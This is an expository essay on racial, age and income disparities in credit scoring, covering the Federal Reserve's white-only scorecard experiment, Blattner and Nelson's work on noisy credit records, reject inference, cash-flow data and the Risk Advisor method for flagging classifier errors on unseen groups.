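Race can influence a score that doesn't use it. Suppose Black people are more likely to default than white people with the same credit file. A model fitted to both groups, without race as an input, may give extra weight to traits that are more common in Black people's files, because those traits partly stand in for race. A model fitted to white people alone can't do this, since everyone in its data belongs to the same group.

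Federal Reserve staff fitted the model to non-Hispanic white people only and then used it to score everyone. They were looking for variables that stand in for race, but the design also shows how a model trained on one group performs on others. They chose white people solely because no other group in the sample was large enough, and they caution that the choice of group may affect the conclusions.

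As an alternative, the staff fitted a model to all the records but gave each racial group its own starting level, which they ignored when calculating scores. This approach assumes that race shifts the outcome by the same amount for everyone in a group.

Either test can be done in two ways. **Refitting** keeps the 19 characteristics and their ranges and re-estimates only the points. **Rebuilding** repeats the whole process, including the choice of characteristics and ranges, so it can also show whether the original model omitted something that predicts well among white people. The 2007 study mainly used refitting, with rebuilding as a check. Staff economists published fuller results for both in 2010.

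### Scores barely moved

Re-estimating the score on white borrowers only left its predictive power virtually unchanged and raised the mean score of Black people by 0.1 point. According to the Federal Reserve, about 2% of all people's scores changed by 5 points or more, and virtually none of these people were in the bottom two-fifths of the ranking.

The small changes in scores are better evidence than the unchanged KS that the re-estimated score stayed about as accurate for Black borrowers. White people made up 63% of the scored sample, so the overall KS could hide a loss of accuracy for a smaller group. But 61% of Black people were in the bottom quarter of the ranking, where scores hardly moved, and if their scores were nearly the same, the accuracy of those scores was too.

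The 2010 figures show the changes in mean score for each group:

| Group | People | Mean score, original model | Change when refitted on white people | Change when rebuilt on white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 146,328 | 54.2 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Black | 21,114 | 25.7 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Hispanic | 15,488 | 37.9 | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| Asian | 8,002 | 54.5 | +0.12 | −0.15 |
| Race unknown | 36,352 | 51.6 | −0.67 | −0.47 |

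The mean score for Black people rose by 0.1 point, but the mean for white people rose slightly more. Because the scores are ranks, one group's mean can rise only if another's falls, and here it fell for people whose race was unknown.

Rebuilding the model on white people changed which characteristics it used, but mostly by replacing them with close substitutes. On one scorecard, for example, the number of accounts with a late payment in the past 18 months replaced the number in the past 12. Critics had worried that loans from finance companies might stand in for race, but the points for those loans were virtually the same in the original and race-neutral models.

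The 2010 tests also covered sex. Refitting the model to men alone or to women alone changed each sex's mean score by less than 0.1 point.

### Groups that do better or worse than their scores imply

A stable score can still mispredict outcomes for a group, so the staff calculated performance residuals. A group's residual is the difference between the share of its members who went bad and the share expected from the whole population's performance at the same scores.

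The Federal Reserve found that Black people had accounts go bad more often than their scores predicted, and that Asian people and immigrants, especially recent immigrants, did so less often. The differences remained after the staff accounted for age, sex, marital status and neighborhood, and loan terms and interest rates explained almost none of them. In a separate survey, Black families had lower incomes, less wealth, heavier debt payments and more unemployment. These may be other reasons for the difference, and credit files record none of them. An imprecise score would also somewhat overpredict repayment for a group with a lower average, as happens with predictions in law school.

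The original model overpredicted good performance for Black people, and the white-only model did so by almost exactly the same amount. Residuals for the two commercial scores were nearly the same too. Leaving Black borrowers out of the fitting did not cause the error, since it was also present when they were included.

White-only records could still cause a harm that this experiment could not detect, because it compared only ranks. To set interest rates, a lender has to use past borrowers to estimate the chance that a loan to someone with a score of, say, 30 goes bad. If all of those past borrowers were white, the estimate would be too low for Black borrowers with the same score. Pooling everyone's records would help only a little, as with law-school grades, because Black people are a small share of the data.

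VantageScore (2022) later tested version 4.0 of its own score, using ZIP codes to estimate ethnicity, and did not find the same residuals. Within each range of scores, default rates for Black or Hispanic borrowers did not differ measurably from those for the whole population, on either credit cards or first mortgages. ZIP codes misclassify many people, which tends to shrink any difference, but this may not fully explain the result, since the Federal Reserve's staff also found worse performance than expected in mainly Black neighborhoods. The newer score may be better, or the difference may be smaller for these two kinds of loan. The company did not test whether the score depends on which borrowers' records were used to build it.

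### Why the weights barely changed

It may seem odd that the relation between credit files and repayment differs by race, yet dropping a group hardly matters. Suppose that the outcome follows

$$y = a + w \cdot x + d\,m + e$$

where $x$ is the credit file, $w$ the weights, $m$ is 1 for Black people and 0 for white people, and $e$ is random error. The relation shift, $d$, is the same for everyone in the group. A regression on white people alone estimates $w$. A regression on both groups that ignores race estimates

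$$w_{\text{pooled}} = w + d\,c$$

where $c$ is the set of weights one would get by using the credit file to predict race. The two models therefore agree if either $d$ or $c$ is small.

The Federal Reserve attributes this mainly to a small $c$, since none of the 19 characteristics had a correlation above 0.1 with race. That can't be the full explanation, because the figures above imply that being Black rather than white has a correlation of about 0.24 with having a major-derogatory file and about 0.33 in absolute value with the score itself.

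A small $d$ matters at least as much. Suppose Black people went bad 5 percentage points more often than white people with the same score. Among Black and white people, the chance that a person is Black is about 0.4 percentage points higher for each one-point drop in score. Ignoring race would therefore add about 0.02 percentage points (5% of 0.4) to the apparent effect of one point of score. But with a KS of 73, that effect is about one percentage point, so the weights would change by only 2%. Past payment behavior predicts future payment so strongly that a moderate difference between groups barely affects the weights.

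Predictions can still be more accurate for one group than the other. A crude classifier might predict "bad" for everyone with a major-derogatory file and "good" for everyone else. If race made no difference within each type of file, it would be wrong about 17% of white people and 29% of Black people. The whole gap (11 points before rounding) would be the covariate term of the error identity, because fewer Black people have the clean files that are easiest to classify. A classifier trained on Black people would use the same rule and make the same errors.

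### Age did change the scores

The staff repeated the experiment with age. They fitted one model only to people aged 40 or over and another to everyone. Both models let the starting level vary with age. With the model fitted to everyone, the mean score of people aged 62 or over rose by 1.5 points and that of people under 30 fell by 0.4. Predictive power stayed the same.

Much of the change came from one characteristic, the average age of a person's accounts. On clean files, the most common range for this average was 16 to 33 months among people under 30 and 110 to 152 months among people aged 62 or over. According to the 2010 analysis, the odds of good performance in the original model were about 2.1 times as high for a person in the older range as for an otherwise identical person in the younger range. In the age-neutral models, they were about 2.6 times as high.

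The formula for race explains this too, with $m$ now standing for age. Older people tend to have older accounts, so $c$ is large for this characteristic. Its weight rose when the staff held age constant, which implies that $d$ is negative, meaning that older people did slightly worse than younger people with otherwise identical files. The original model partly allowed for this by giving less credit for old accounts.

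Neutral weights do not always make scores more accurate. Under the age-neutral model, people aged 62 or over had bad credit outcomes 0.3 percentage points more often than their scores implied, compared with 0.1 points under the original model. For people under 30, the error shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1.

These effects are small even when a whole age range is missing. The model fitted only to people aged 40 or over lowered the mean score of people under 30 by less than half a point.

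Credit scores for recent immigrants are too low. The 2010 analysis defined this group as people aged 30 or over who had applied for a Social Security card within the past ten years. Their American credit files are short, like those of young people, but they repay like others of their own age, so they are a lower risk than people born in the United States with the same file. White-only weights raised their mean score by 0.3 points, but age-neutral weights lowered it by about 0.7, which made the error worse.

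Removing the average age of accounts from the score would help recent immigrants but harm others. Among people with clean files, it would cut the gap in mean score between recent immigrants and people born in the United States from 14.6 points to 7.6. But the scores of 46% of people with clean files would move at least a point in the wrong direction, compared with 30% in the right direction. The Federal Reserve suggests adding information instead, such as credit histories from immigrants' home countries and payments for rent and utilities.

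### Limits of the experiment

The staff had too few records to set some aside for testing, so they tested the models on the records used to estimate them. This favored the original model for Black borrowers, because only that model had been estimated with their outcomes. The white-only model still produced practically the same scores as the original, so this weakness does not undermine the result.

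The choice of comparison is a bigger concern, because Black people were only 9% of the scored sample and the original model was already fitted mostly to others. If different weights suited Black borrowers better, neither model would have been likely to reflect them. Fitting a model to Black people alone would have tested this, but the sample was too small for some types of file. The Federal Reserve mentions an old rule of thumb that building a scorecard takes 1,500 bad cases. Based on the average bad rate for each type of file, the sample had about 8,600 bad cases among Black people with major-derogatory files, but only about 1,000 among those with thin files and 370 among those with clean ones.

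The experiment also covers only people who already had credit. Of the original 301,536 people, 69,069 lacked at least one of the two commercial scores, usually because they had no credit accounts. Black people, young people and residents of low-income areas were more likely to lack scores.

The data on race were sometimes uncertain. Before 1981, applicants for a Social Security card could choose only "white", "Black" or "other", so the staff used a statistical model to estimate who would later have chosen another category. The Federal Reserve notes that this mainly affected the Asian, Hispanic and Native American groups, so it is unlikely to explain the result for Black borrowers.

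The economy was fairly strong in 2003 and 2004, before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. If one group lost more jobs than another in a recession, that could change how credit files relate to repayment. The staff warn that other periods may give different results.

The model was simple even for its time. It had three scorecards, while commercial developers used more and typically fitted them to at least a million people. It also added up points for separate characteristics, whereas many machine-learning models can use combinations of them. Combinations may predict race better than any single characteristic does, which would make $c$ larger, so white-only training could change the scores more. Economists have since used credit reports to build machine-learning models that predict default better than conventional scores do, including for minority borrowers, whose scores tend to be less precise.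 Nobody seems to have repeated the white-only experiment with such a model.

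## Credit records that say less about some borrowers

Leaving Black borrowers out of the Federal Reserve's scorecard barely changed anyone's score. But such a score can still be bad at telling good risks from bad ones within a group whose credit records contain less information. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found this problem among American mortgage applicants.

They linked TransUnion credit reports on 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017, to property deeds, public data on 6,954 mortgage lenders and a marketing firm's file of names and addresses. They had no record of race, so they inferred it from names and addresses and put all minority groups into one category. "Low-income" applicants are those in the bottom quarter by estimated income. They examined the VantageScore 3.0 credit score.

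### How rejected applicants handled their other debts

Mortgage lenders can't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so Blattner and Nelson looked at those applicants' other debts. They counted a mortgage lender's check of a credit file as an application, and treated the application as rejected if no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters. This method also counts people who changed their minds as rejected. About 91% of rejected applicants had a loan or card, so their credit reports showed whether they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line within two years. Of the rejected applicants, 36.2% fell that far behind on some account, compared with 9.5% of approved applicants.

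Falling 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan, is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default. Among approved applicants, 42% of those who fell that far behind on another debt also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with 4% of everyone else. But 65% of the people who fell behind on their mortgage had not fallen 90 days behind on another debt. Blattner and Nelson also estimated the score's accuracy for mortgage default itself and reached a similar conclusion about the groups.

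The score's AUROC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, which is 7% lower. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones, which is 9% lower. These percentages understate the difference because random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The score's advantage over guessing is 16% smaller for minority applicants and 22% smaller for low-income ones.

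In a later version of the paper, Blattner and Nelson add that the gaps tend to be smaller among approved applicants. A lender that checked the score only on its own customers would therefore underestimate these gaps.

### A poor model or poor records

There are several possible reasons for a lower AUROC, and they call for different remedies. Let $f(X)$ be the predicted chance of default from an ordinary model fitted to everyone's current credit records $X$, and let θ be a person's true chance of default. Blattner and Nelson split the error for someone in group $g$ like this:

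$$f(X)-\theta = \underbrace{[f(X)-f_g(X)]}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{[f_g(X)-f_g(\tilde X)] + [f_g(\tilde X)-\bar f_g(\bar X)]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{[\bar f_g(\bar X)-\theta]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

Here $f_g$ is a model fitted to that group alone, and $\tilde X$ is what the person's credit report would contain with a fuller history. The data $\bar X$ add every other useful source, such as bank transactions, and $\bar f_g$ is the model fitted to $\bar X$. The terms in the middle cancel, so the sum is exact.

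A developer can reduce approximation error, which includes the bias and variance that Chen and colleagues measured on the Adult dataset, by fitting a better model. Fixing data error requires different records. Irreducible error remains even with the best records, for example because one group's incomes are more exposed to recessions.

Blattner and Nelson measured approximation error by training their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 23% of them from minority groups, using up to 219 characteristics of each credit file. They then tried to reduce the error with a separate model for each group, and with a single model that gave the groups equal total weight.

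| AUROC | Non-minority | Minority | Gap | Gap between higher- and low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.086 |
| Boosted trees, one model | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| Boosted trees, separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| Boosted trees, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Neither repair made much difference. The separate models also used similar characteristics in similar ways, which is consistent with the Federal Reserve's result. Blattner and Nelson conclude that credit files relate to default in much the same way in each group.

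That conclusion holds for ranking people but not necessarily for predicting how many will default. If everyone in a group were somewhat riskier than predicted from their file, AUROC would not change. Blattner and Nelson also report the mean squared error of the predictions, but it would rise only slightly. Predictions that were 5 percentage points too low for a whole group would add 0.0025 to an error of about 0.124.

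There is good evidence that people of different races with the same credit score fall behind on debts at different rates. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to Census and tax records, including self-reported race, for over 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of white and 39% of Asian people. VantageScore had found no such difference. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and showed that it came mainly from using ZIP codes to estimate ethnicity.

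### Thin files and damaged files

Lower accuracy for minority applicants may come from their credit records rather than from the models. Blattner and Nelson found that VantageScore's AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was 0.82 for people with no past default and 0.72 for people with a serious one. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default.

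Blattner and Nelson sorted credit files into nine types by thickness, past default and whether the person had ever had a mortgage. They call a file thin if it has fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history, a much looser definition than the Federal Reserve's. They then used a Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition to estimate how much of the gap in AUROC came from differences in how common each type was. These differences accounted for 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. They describe this as a rough calculation, since a group's AUROC is not really an average of the AUROCs of its parts.

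Three of the nine types show most of what is going on:

| Type of file | Share of non-minority applicants | Share of minority applicants | AUROC, non-minority | AUROC, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, no past default | 15% | 14% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Thin, serious past default | 11% | 24% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Thick, with a mortgage, no past default | 25% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The bigger difference between the groups is in serious defaults, although people often summarize this research as being about thin files. Across all nine types, 53% of minority applicants and 32% of others had a serious default on file, while thin files without a default were equally common in both groups. Bakker and colleagues found the same pattern in the general population. By age 30, Black people had 10 accounts on average and white people 11, but 73% of Black people and 36% of white people had fallen 90 days behind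 on something in the previous four years. The most common cause was an unpaid household bill, such as phone or electricity, that had gone to a debt collector.

The other half of the gap is mostly among people with clean files, where the score has to predict a first default. This may be because minority and low-income borrowers use lenders that don't report to the main credit bureaus. Blattner and Nelson tested this by adding records of payday loans (small, expensive, short-term loans) to their models, but the gap did not narrow. They now lean toward irreducible error as the explanation, because minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes.

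The evidence for that is indirect. Bakker and colleagues found that income, including how much it fluctuates, explains at most 19% of the differences in delinquency between groups. This makes unstable income a less convincing explanation for the whole remainder, but it doesn't refute the idea, because they were explaining how often people fall behind rather than how predictable it is. The remainder also may not be "irreducible", since only one extra source of data has been tried.

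### What noise does to mortgage approvals

AUROC is an imperfect measure of noise. It also falls when the people in a group have similar true risks, since even a perfect score can't separate them well. To tell these apart, and to estimate what noise costs borrowers, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender:

1. Each applicant has a true creditworthiness, θ, that nobody can see. Within each group it follows a bell curve with average μ.
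2. The lender sees two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$. One is the credit score and the other combines everything else the lender knows, such as the applicant's other debts and the size of the loan relative to the house. Each signal is θ plus random noise.
3. The lender estimates θ by averaging the signals with the group's average, giving more weight to whatever is more precise:

$$x = \frac{h_1 s_1 + h_2 s_2 + h_0\,\mu}{h_1 + h_2 + h_0}$$

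4. The lender approves the application if $x$ is above a cutoff.

Each $h$ is a precision, meaning 1 divided by a variance. The precisions $h_1$ and $h_2$ describe the noise in the signals, and $h_0$ describes true creditworthiness within the group.

Suppose a group's average creditworthiness is 0, and the lender's only other information about an applicant from that group is a credit score of 2. If the variance of the noise in the score is a quarter of the variance of true creditworthiness, the lender estimates the applicant's creditworthiness at 1.6. If the two variances are equal, the estimate is 1. With a cutoff of 1.2, the applicant gets the mortgage in the first case but not in the second. Noise therefore hurts good applicants most in groups whose average is below the cutoff. Lenders in the model know each group's average and the noise in its scores, but US law forbids real lenders to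 use race this way.

Nobody can observe θ, so Blattner and Nelson looked for the values that best reproduced what they could observe, including each group's approval rate, the average scores of approved and rejected applicants, how steeply default falls as scores rise, and the default rate of borrowers who were only just approved. These borrowers should default clearly more often than the average borrower if lenders have good information, and about as often if lenders are mostly guessing.

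Under the Community Reinvestment Act, regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer neighborhoods. Banks approve more loans there shortly before an exam, and these extra loans go to borderline borrowers. If a bank makes ten extra loans and later has three extra defaults, its borderline borrowers have a default rate of 30%. The actual estimates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others.

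In the fitted model, the standard deviation of the noise in scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. It is only 1.2 times as large for low-income applicants as for higher-income applicants, although the AUROC gap was wider between these two groups. True creditworthiness also varies much less among low-income applicants, so much of their lower AUROC probably comes from their risks being similar to one another rather than from noise.

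Blattner and Nelson then asked what would happen if each disadvantaged group's scores became as precise as those of its comparison group while everyone's true risk stayed the same.

| | Minority | Low-income |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in the fitted model | 37.4% | 35.7% |
| Approval rate with equally precise scores | 45.4% | 36.5% |
| Approval rate of the comparison group | 54.5% | 53.5% |
| Share of the approval gap closed | 47% | 4% |

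According to the paper's abstract, equal precision could roughly halve disparities in approval for disadvantaged groups. This is right for minority applicants but greatly overstates the reduction for low-income ones. The low-income figures are also less reliable, because the estimated default rate for borderline borrowers, 13.8%, has a standard error of 7.9 points. Part of the gain for minority applicants comes from fewer mistakes, as the share of rejected applicants whom a fully informed lender would have approved falls from 9.7% to 6.0%.

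These figures come from a May 2021 draft. A June 2021 version keeps the main figures and mainly changes how it classifies the causes. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2024 draft, which they say found no evidence of miscalibration between groups of mortgage applicants. In 2021, Blattner and Nelson had found that default rates differed between groups at the same score, but argued that noise alone could produce the differences.

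### When only approved borrowers have outcomes

Blattner and Nelson could follow rejected applicants because they had everybody's credit reports. A lender that trains a model on its own customers has only the people it approved as a training group, so the applicants it rejected are the unseen group. By the approval rates above, lenders never see how a mortgage would have turned out for 63% of minority applicants, compared with 46% of others.

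**Reject inference** means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid, so that a model can learn from all applicants. An invented example shows why a lender might need it. A thousand applicants have identical credit files. Half have steady jobs and a 10% chance of default, and half have unsteady jobs and a 35% chance. The loan officer asks about work but doesn't record the answers, and mostly approves people with steady jobs.

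| | Steady job | Unsteady job | Default rate if given a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 100 | 15% |
| Rejected | 100 | 400 | 30% |
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 22.5% |

A model trained on the approved applicants will predict a 15% default rate for people with this file. If the bank replaces the officer with the model and lends to anyone whose predicted risk is under 20%, it will approve all 1,000 people and expect 150 defaults, but 225 people will default.

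If the officer had relied on the credit file alone, the model would lack data only on the kinds of files the officer never approved.

*Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reviews the usual corrections, most of which are hard to apply to the example. Augmentation gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble rejected ones, but everyone's file in the example is identical, so the estimate stays at 15%. Heckman's correction, which Linn and Hastings used on law-school grades, could in principle detect that the officer knew something beyond the files, but it depends on the same kind of assumptions as it did there. Credit-bureau data on rejected applicants provides real outcomes, as in Blattner and Nelson's study, but buying it isn't realistic for every lender.

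Another approach, self-learning, labels rejected applicants with the model's own predictions and then retrains the model. In the example, it would only repeat the 15%. It can help more when the recorded features distinguish good rejected applicants from bad ones. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) adapted the method and found that the new version beat both ordinary self-learning and earlier corrections on real credit data. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and doesn't show what happens when loan officers acted on information they didn't record.

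It is also hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Suppose a method raises the prediction in the example to the true 22.5%. The corrected model would look worse than the uncorrected one when tested on approved applicants, because only 15% of them default. A fair test needs outcomes for a representative sample of all applicants. The surest way to get one is to lend to some people at random, which is expensive when rejected applicants default twice as often as approved ones. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) proposes separate corrections for training and evaluation. Its survey of earlier studies records whether each had a representative test sample, which is worth checking before believing a reported improvement.

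People who can't get a loan also can't build up a history of repaying one, so their next score will be based on a thinner file. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis, after a theory that unemployment can become entrenched in a similar way.

### Better models and bank-account data

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about better models. They trained a combination of a neural network and boosted trees on Experian credit reports for a million households, and tested each version on data from two years later. The model's AUROC averaged about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a widely used credit score. Accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, which they attribute to the model's better handling of thin files, files with few types of credit and files with past defaults. The model also relied less on the length of credit history,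 which explained 8% of the variation in its rankings and 15% of the variation in the conventional score.

These results are compatible with Blattner and Nelson's, although Albanesi and Vamossy present them as a contradiction. In Blattner and Nelson's table, replacing VantageScore with boosted trees raises AUROC by 6.6 points for minority applicants and 5.8 points for others. The trees rank minority applicants better than VantageScore ranks other applicants. So a better model may help minority borrowers considerably and still leave most of the gap.

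Both comparisons have limitations. Blattner and Nelson trained their trees on mortgage applicants and on the exact outcome they tested, which gave the trees an advantage over VantageScore. Albanesi and Vamossy knew borrowers' locations only by ZIP code and had no individual data on race.

Lenders can instead add information from outside the credit report, usually called alternative data. Lenders in parts of Africa use mobile-network records, according to *Cash Flow Underwriting with Bank Transaction Data* (2025). In the United States, much of the interest is in cash-flow data, meaning the deposits, spending and balances in a person's bank account.

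*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), from the research organization FinRegLab, compared the effects of changing the type of model and adding data on the same borrowers. It tested logistic regression and boosted trees, each with and without cash-flow data from bank accounts, against repayment on new accounts. Boosted trees improved accuracy by up to 2% over logistic regression on the same data, and raised approval rates by up to 4% in simulations with cutoffs typical of mainstream lenders. Adding cash-flow data to credit reports or scores helped less. Combining boosted trees with cash-flow data gave the most accurate model, and all subgroups benefited.

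The result may understate the benefit of cash-flow data. FinRegLab had too little data on people with little or no credit history to measure the benefit for them well, and their bank accounts should add the most information. The study also followed borrowers for only 12 months because of the pandemic.

Data on small-business loans provide a partial substitute. FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025), with researchers at New York University, examined about 38,000 small-business loans from online lenders. Adding cash-flow data to the owner's personal credit score improved predictions, particularly for young businesses, which have short records of their own. But the study covered only businesses that got loans, so it too lacks outcomes for those that didn't.

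Blattner and Nelson found a gap among people with clean files, and they name bank data as a source they could not rule out. Testing whether bank data would close that gap would require adding it to models like theirs and comparing the groups.

More accurate scores aren't necessarily higher on average. Bakker and colleagues argue that changes to credit scoring can't easily close the racial gap in access to credit, because the gap in scores already understates the gap in later delinquency. They cite work by Fuster and colleagues on mortgage applications, which found that adding more account information would widen the gap in scores between Black and white applicants. This doesn't conflict with the higher minority approval rate in Blattner and Nelson's model, because when a group's average score is below the cutoff, better information can move more of its good applicants above the cutoff without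 raising the average.

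## Predicting a classifier's mistakes on a group it never saw

Blattner and Nelson could measure how well a credit score worked for minority applicants because they could see who later fell behind on payments. A developer with no outcomes for group B has only its members' features and the model's predictions for them. The most useful warning would be a score that is high when a prediction is likely to be wrong.

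In *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) built a tool called Risk Advisor to produce such scores. They removed women from the Adult training records and Black students from the bar-passage training records, then tested the classifiers on both the included and the excluded groups. The scores were fairly good at detecting wrong predictions. Using the scores to identify people from the excluded group had some success for Black students and almost none for women.

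### A second model that learns from the first one's errors

Risk Advisor needs a classifier's training records and predictions but not its inner workings, so it can be added to any type of classifier. It works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on group A. Lahoti and colleagues used logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the two outcomes.
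2. Run the classifier on its own training records and mark each prediction as right ($z=0$) or wrong ($z=1$).
3. Train ten boosted-tree models to predict $z$ from a person's features. Each starts from a different random seed and builds its trees on random parts of the data, so the ten differ a little.
4. For a new person with features $x$, average the ten models' estimates $p_m(x)$ of the chance that the classifier is wrong:

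$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} p_m(x)$$

Using training errors in step 2 is risky, because a flexible classifier can fit its training records almost perfectly and leave few errors to learn from. The random forest is flexible enough for this to happen, but its results don't seem to have suffered.

Lahoti and colleagues justify the approach with Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. It limits how uncertain an outcome $Y$ can be, given how uncertain it is whether a prediction of it is wrong:

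$$H(Y\mid X) \le H(Z\mid X) + P(Z\mid X)\,\log_2(K-1)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $P(Z\mid X)$ is the chance of an error and $K$ is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, such as passing and failing, the last term is zero. The inequality then holds because anyone who knows the prediction and whether it is right also knows the outcome.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

For a yes-or-no question with a chance $p$ of "yes", the entropy is

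$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when $p$ is one half. Risk Advisor splits the entropy of the averaged estimate like this:

$$\underbrace{h(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m} h(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m} h(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty of the individual models. The epistemic part is whatever their disagreement adds. With two models instead of ten, the sums are easy to do by hand:

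| The two models' estimates | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 | 0 |

In the first row, each model's prediction is fairly confident, but the predictions conflict, which usually means the models were trained on too few similar records. In the second row, all the models give roughly even odds, and training on more records of the same kind would probably not change that.

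Finally, Lahoti and colleagues add the estimated chance of an error to both kinds of uncertainty to get a risk score:

$$\text{risk score} = \bar p + h(\bar p)$$

The two kinds of uncertainty add up to the total, which depends only on $\bar p$, so splitting them has no effect on the risk score. The slope of the score is $1+\log_2\frac{1-\bar p}{\bar p}$, which is positive until $\bar p$ reaches two-thirds. Below that point, the score ranks people in the same order as the estimated chance of an error. Above it, the score falls, so a prediction that is certain to be wrong gets a score of 1, the same as one with a 23% chance of being wrong. Few predictions are likely to have a $\bar p$ that high, so any success the risk score has at finding errors comes almost entirely from the error-predicting models.

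### Finding the wrong predictions

Lahoti and colleagues measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. They compared the risk score with each classifier's own measure of confidence and with Trust Score, an older method that checks whether a person is closer to training records with the predicted outcome or to those with the other one.

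| Training records | Classifier | Own confidence | Trust Score | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar passage, no Black students | Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| | Neural network | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| | Random forest | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| | Support vector machine | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Adult, no women | Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| | Neural network | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
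| | Random forest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| | Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The risk score ranks first in every row, but in half of them it beats the classifier's own confidence by only one or two points. It leads by 12 points for logistic regression on bar passage, though this may be partly because the classifier's confidence is a weak baseline there. A classifier trained on white graduates predicts that nearly everyone will pass, so finding its errors is almost the same task as predicting who will fail. Wightman's regression on LSAT scores and law-school grades had an AUROC of about 0.87 for bar passage, on a different version of the data, so an ordinary model can predict failure about as well as the risk score.

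Leaving a group out hardly affected these figures. When Lahoti and colleagues trained logistic regression on everyone, the risk score had an AUROC of 0.83 on bar passage and 0.80 on Adult, while the classifier's own confidence had 0.70 and 0.80. The paper doesn't report error rates or AUROC by group, so although the similar figures could mean that errors in the unseen group were as easy to find as the others, they don't show whether the score works for that group.

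A pooled AUROC can look reasonably good even if the score can't tell right predictions from wrong ones within each group. Chen and colleagues' random forest misclassified roughly 20% of men and 8% of women in Adult. In a test with equal numbers of men and women, a score that rated every man as more likely to be misclassified than every woman, but gave everyone of the same sex the same rating, would have an AUROC of about 0.62.

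### Finding the people from the unseen group

Epistemic uncertainty should be high for people unlike those in the training data. To test this, Lahoti and colleagues mixed equal numbers of people from the training group and the unseen group, and checked how often a random person from the unseen group had higher epistemic uncertainty than a random person from the training group. They ran the same test with classifiers trained on white wines and applied to red ones, and with classifiers trained on American heart patients and applied to British, Swiss and Hungarian ones. The ranges cover the four types of classifier.

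| Unseen group | Classifier's own uncertainty | Trust Score | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black law students | 0.61–0.68 | 0.62–0.68 | 0.68–0.72 |
| Women in Adult | 0.42–0.64 | 0.42 | 0.48–0.57 |
| Red wines | 0.25–0.84 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.81–0.91 |
| Heart patients abroad | 0.55–0.67 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.54–0.74 |

The paper's text claims more than its results support. The AUROC for epistemic uncertainty is 0.48 for women with the support vector machine, although the text says it is always above 0.5. With the neural network on heart patients, epistemic uncertainty gets 0.54, against 0.63 for the network's own confidence and 0.65 for Trust Score, although the text says it consistently beats both by a significant margin. The random forest's own epistemic measure is also better at spotting women (0.64 against 0.54).

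### Why women don't stand out

Black law students are easier to identify largely because their test scores are lower on average. In Wightman's data, 88% of Black examinees and 41% of white ones had below-average LSAT scores. A rule that flagged everyone below the average would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.88 − 0.41)/2, or about 0.74, for telling Black examinees from white ones. That is slightly higher than Risk Advisor's AUROC, and the rule needs no model. The difference in scores also explains why the logistic model's own confidence reached an AUROC of 0.68. The model is less confident about students with low scores because they are closer to the cutoff between passing and failing.

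Women in Adult have the opposite problem. Few of them earn more than $50,000, and many have records that lead a model trained on men to predict confidently that they don't. Most of the confidence measures therefore score women as safer than men, so their AUROCs are below 0.5.

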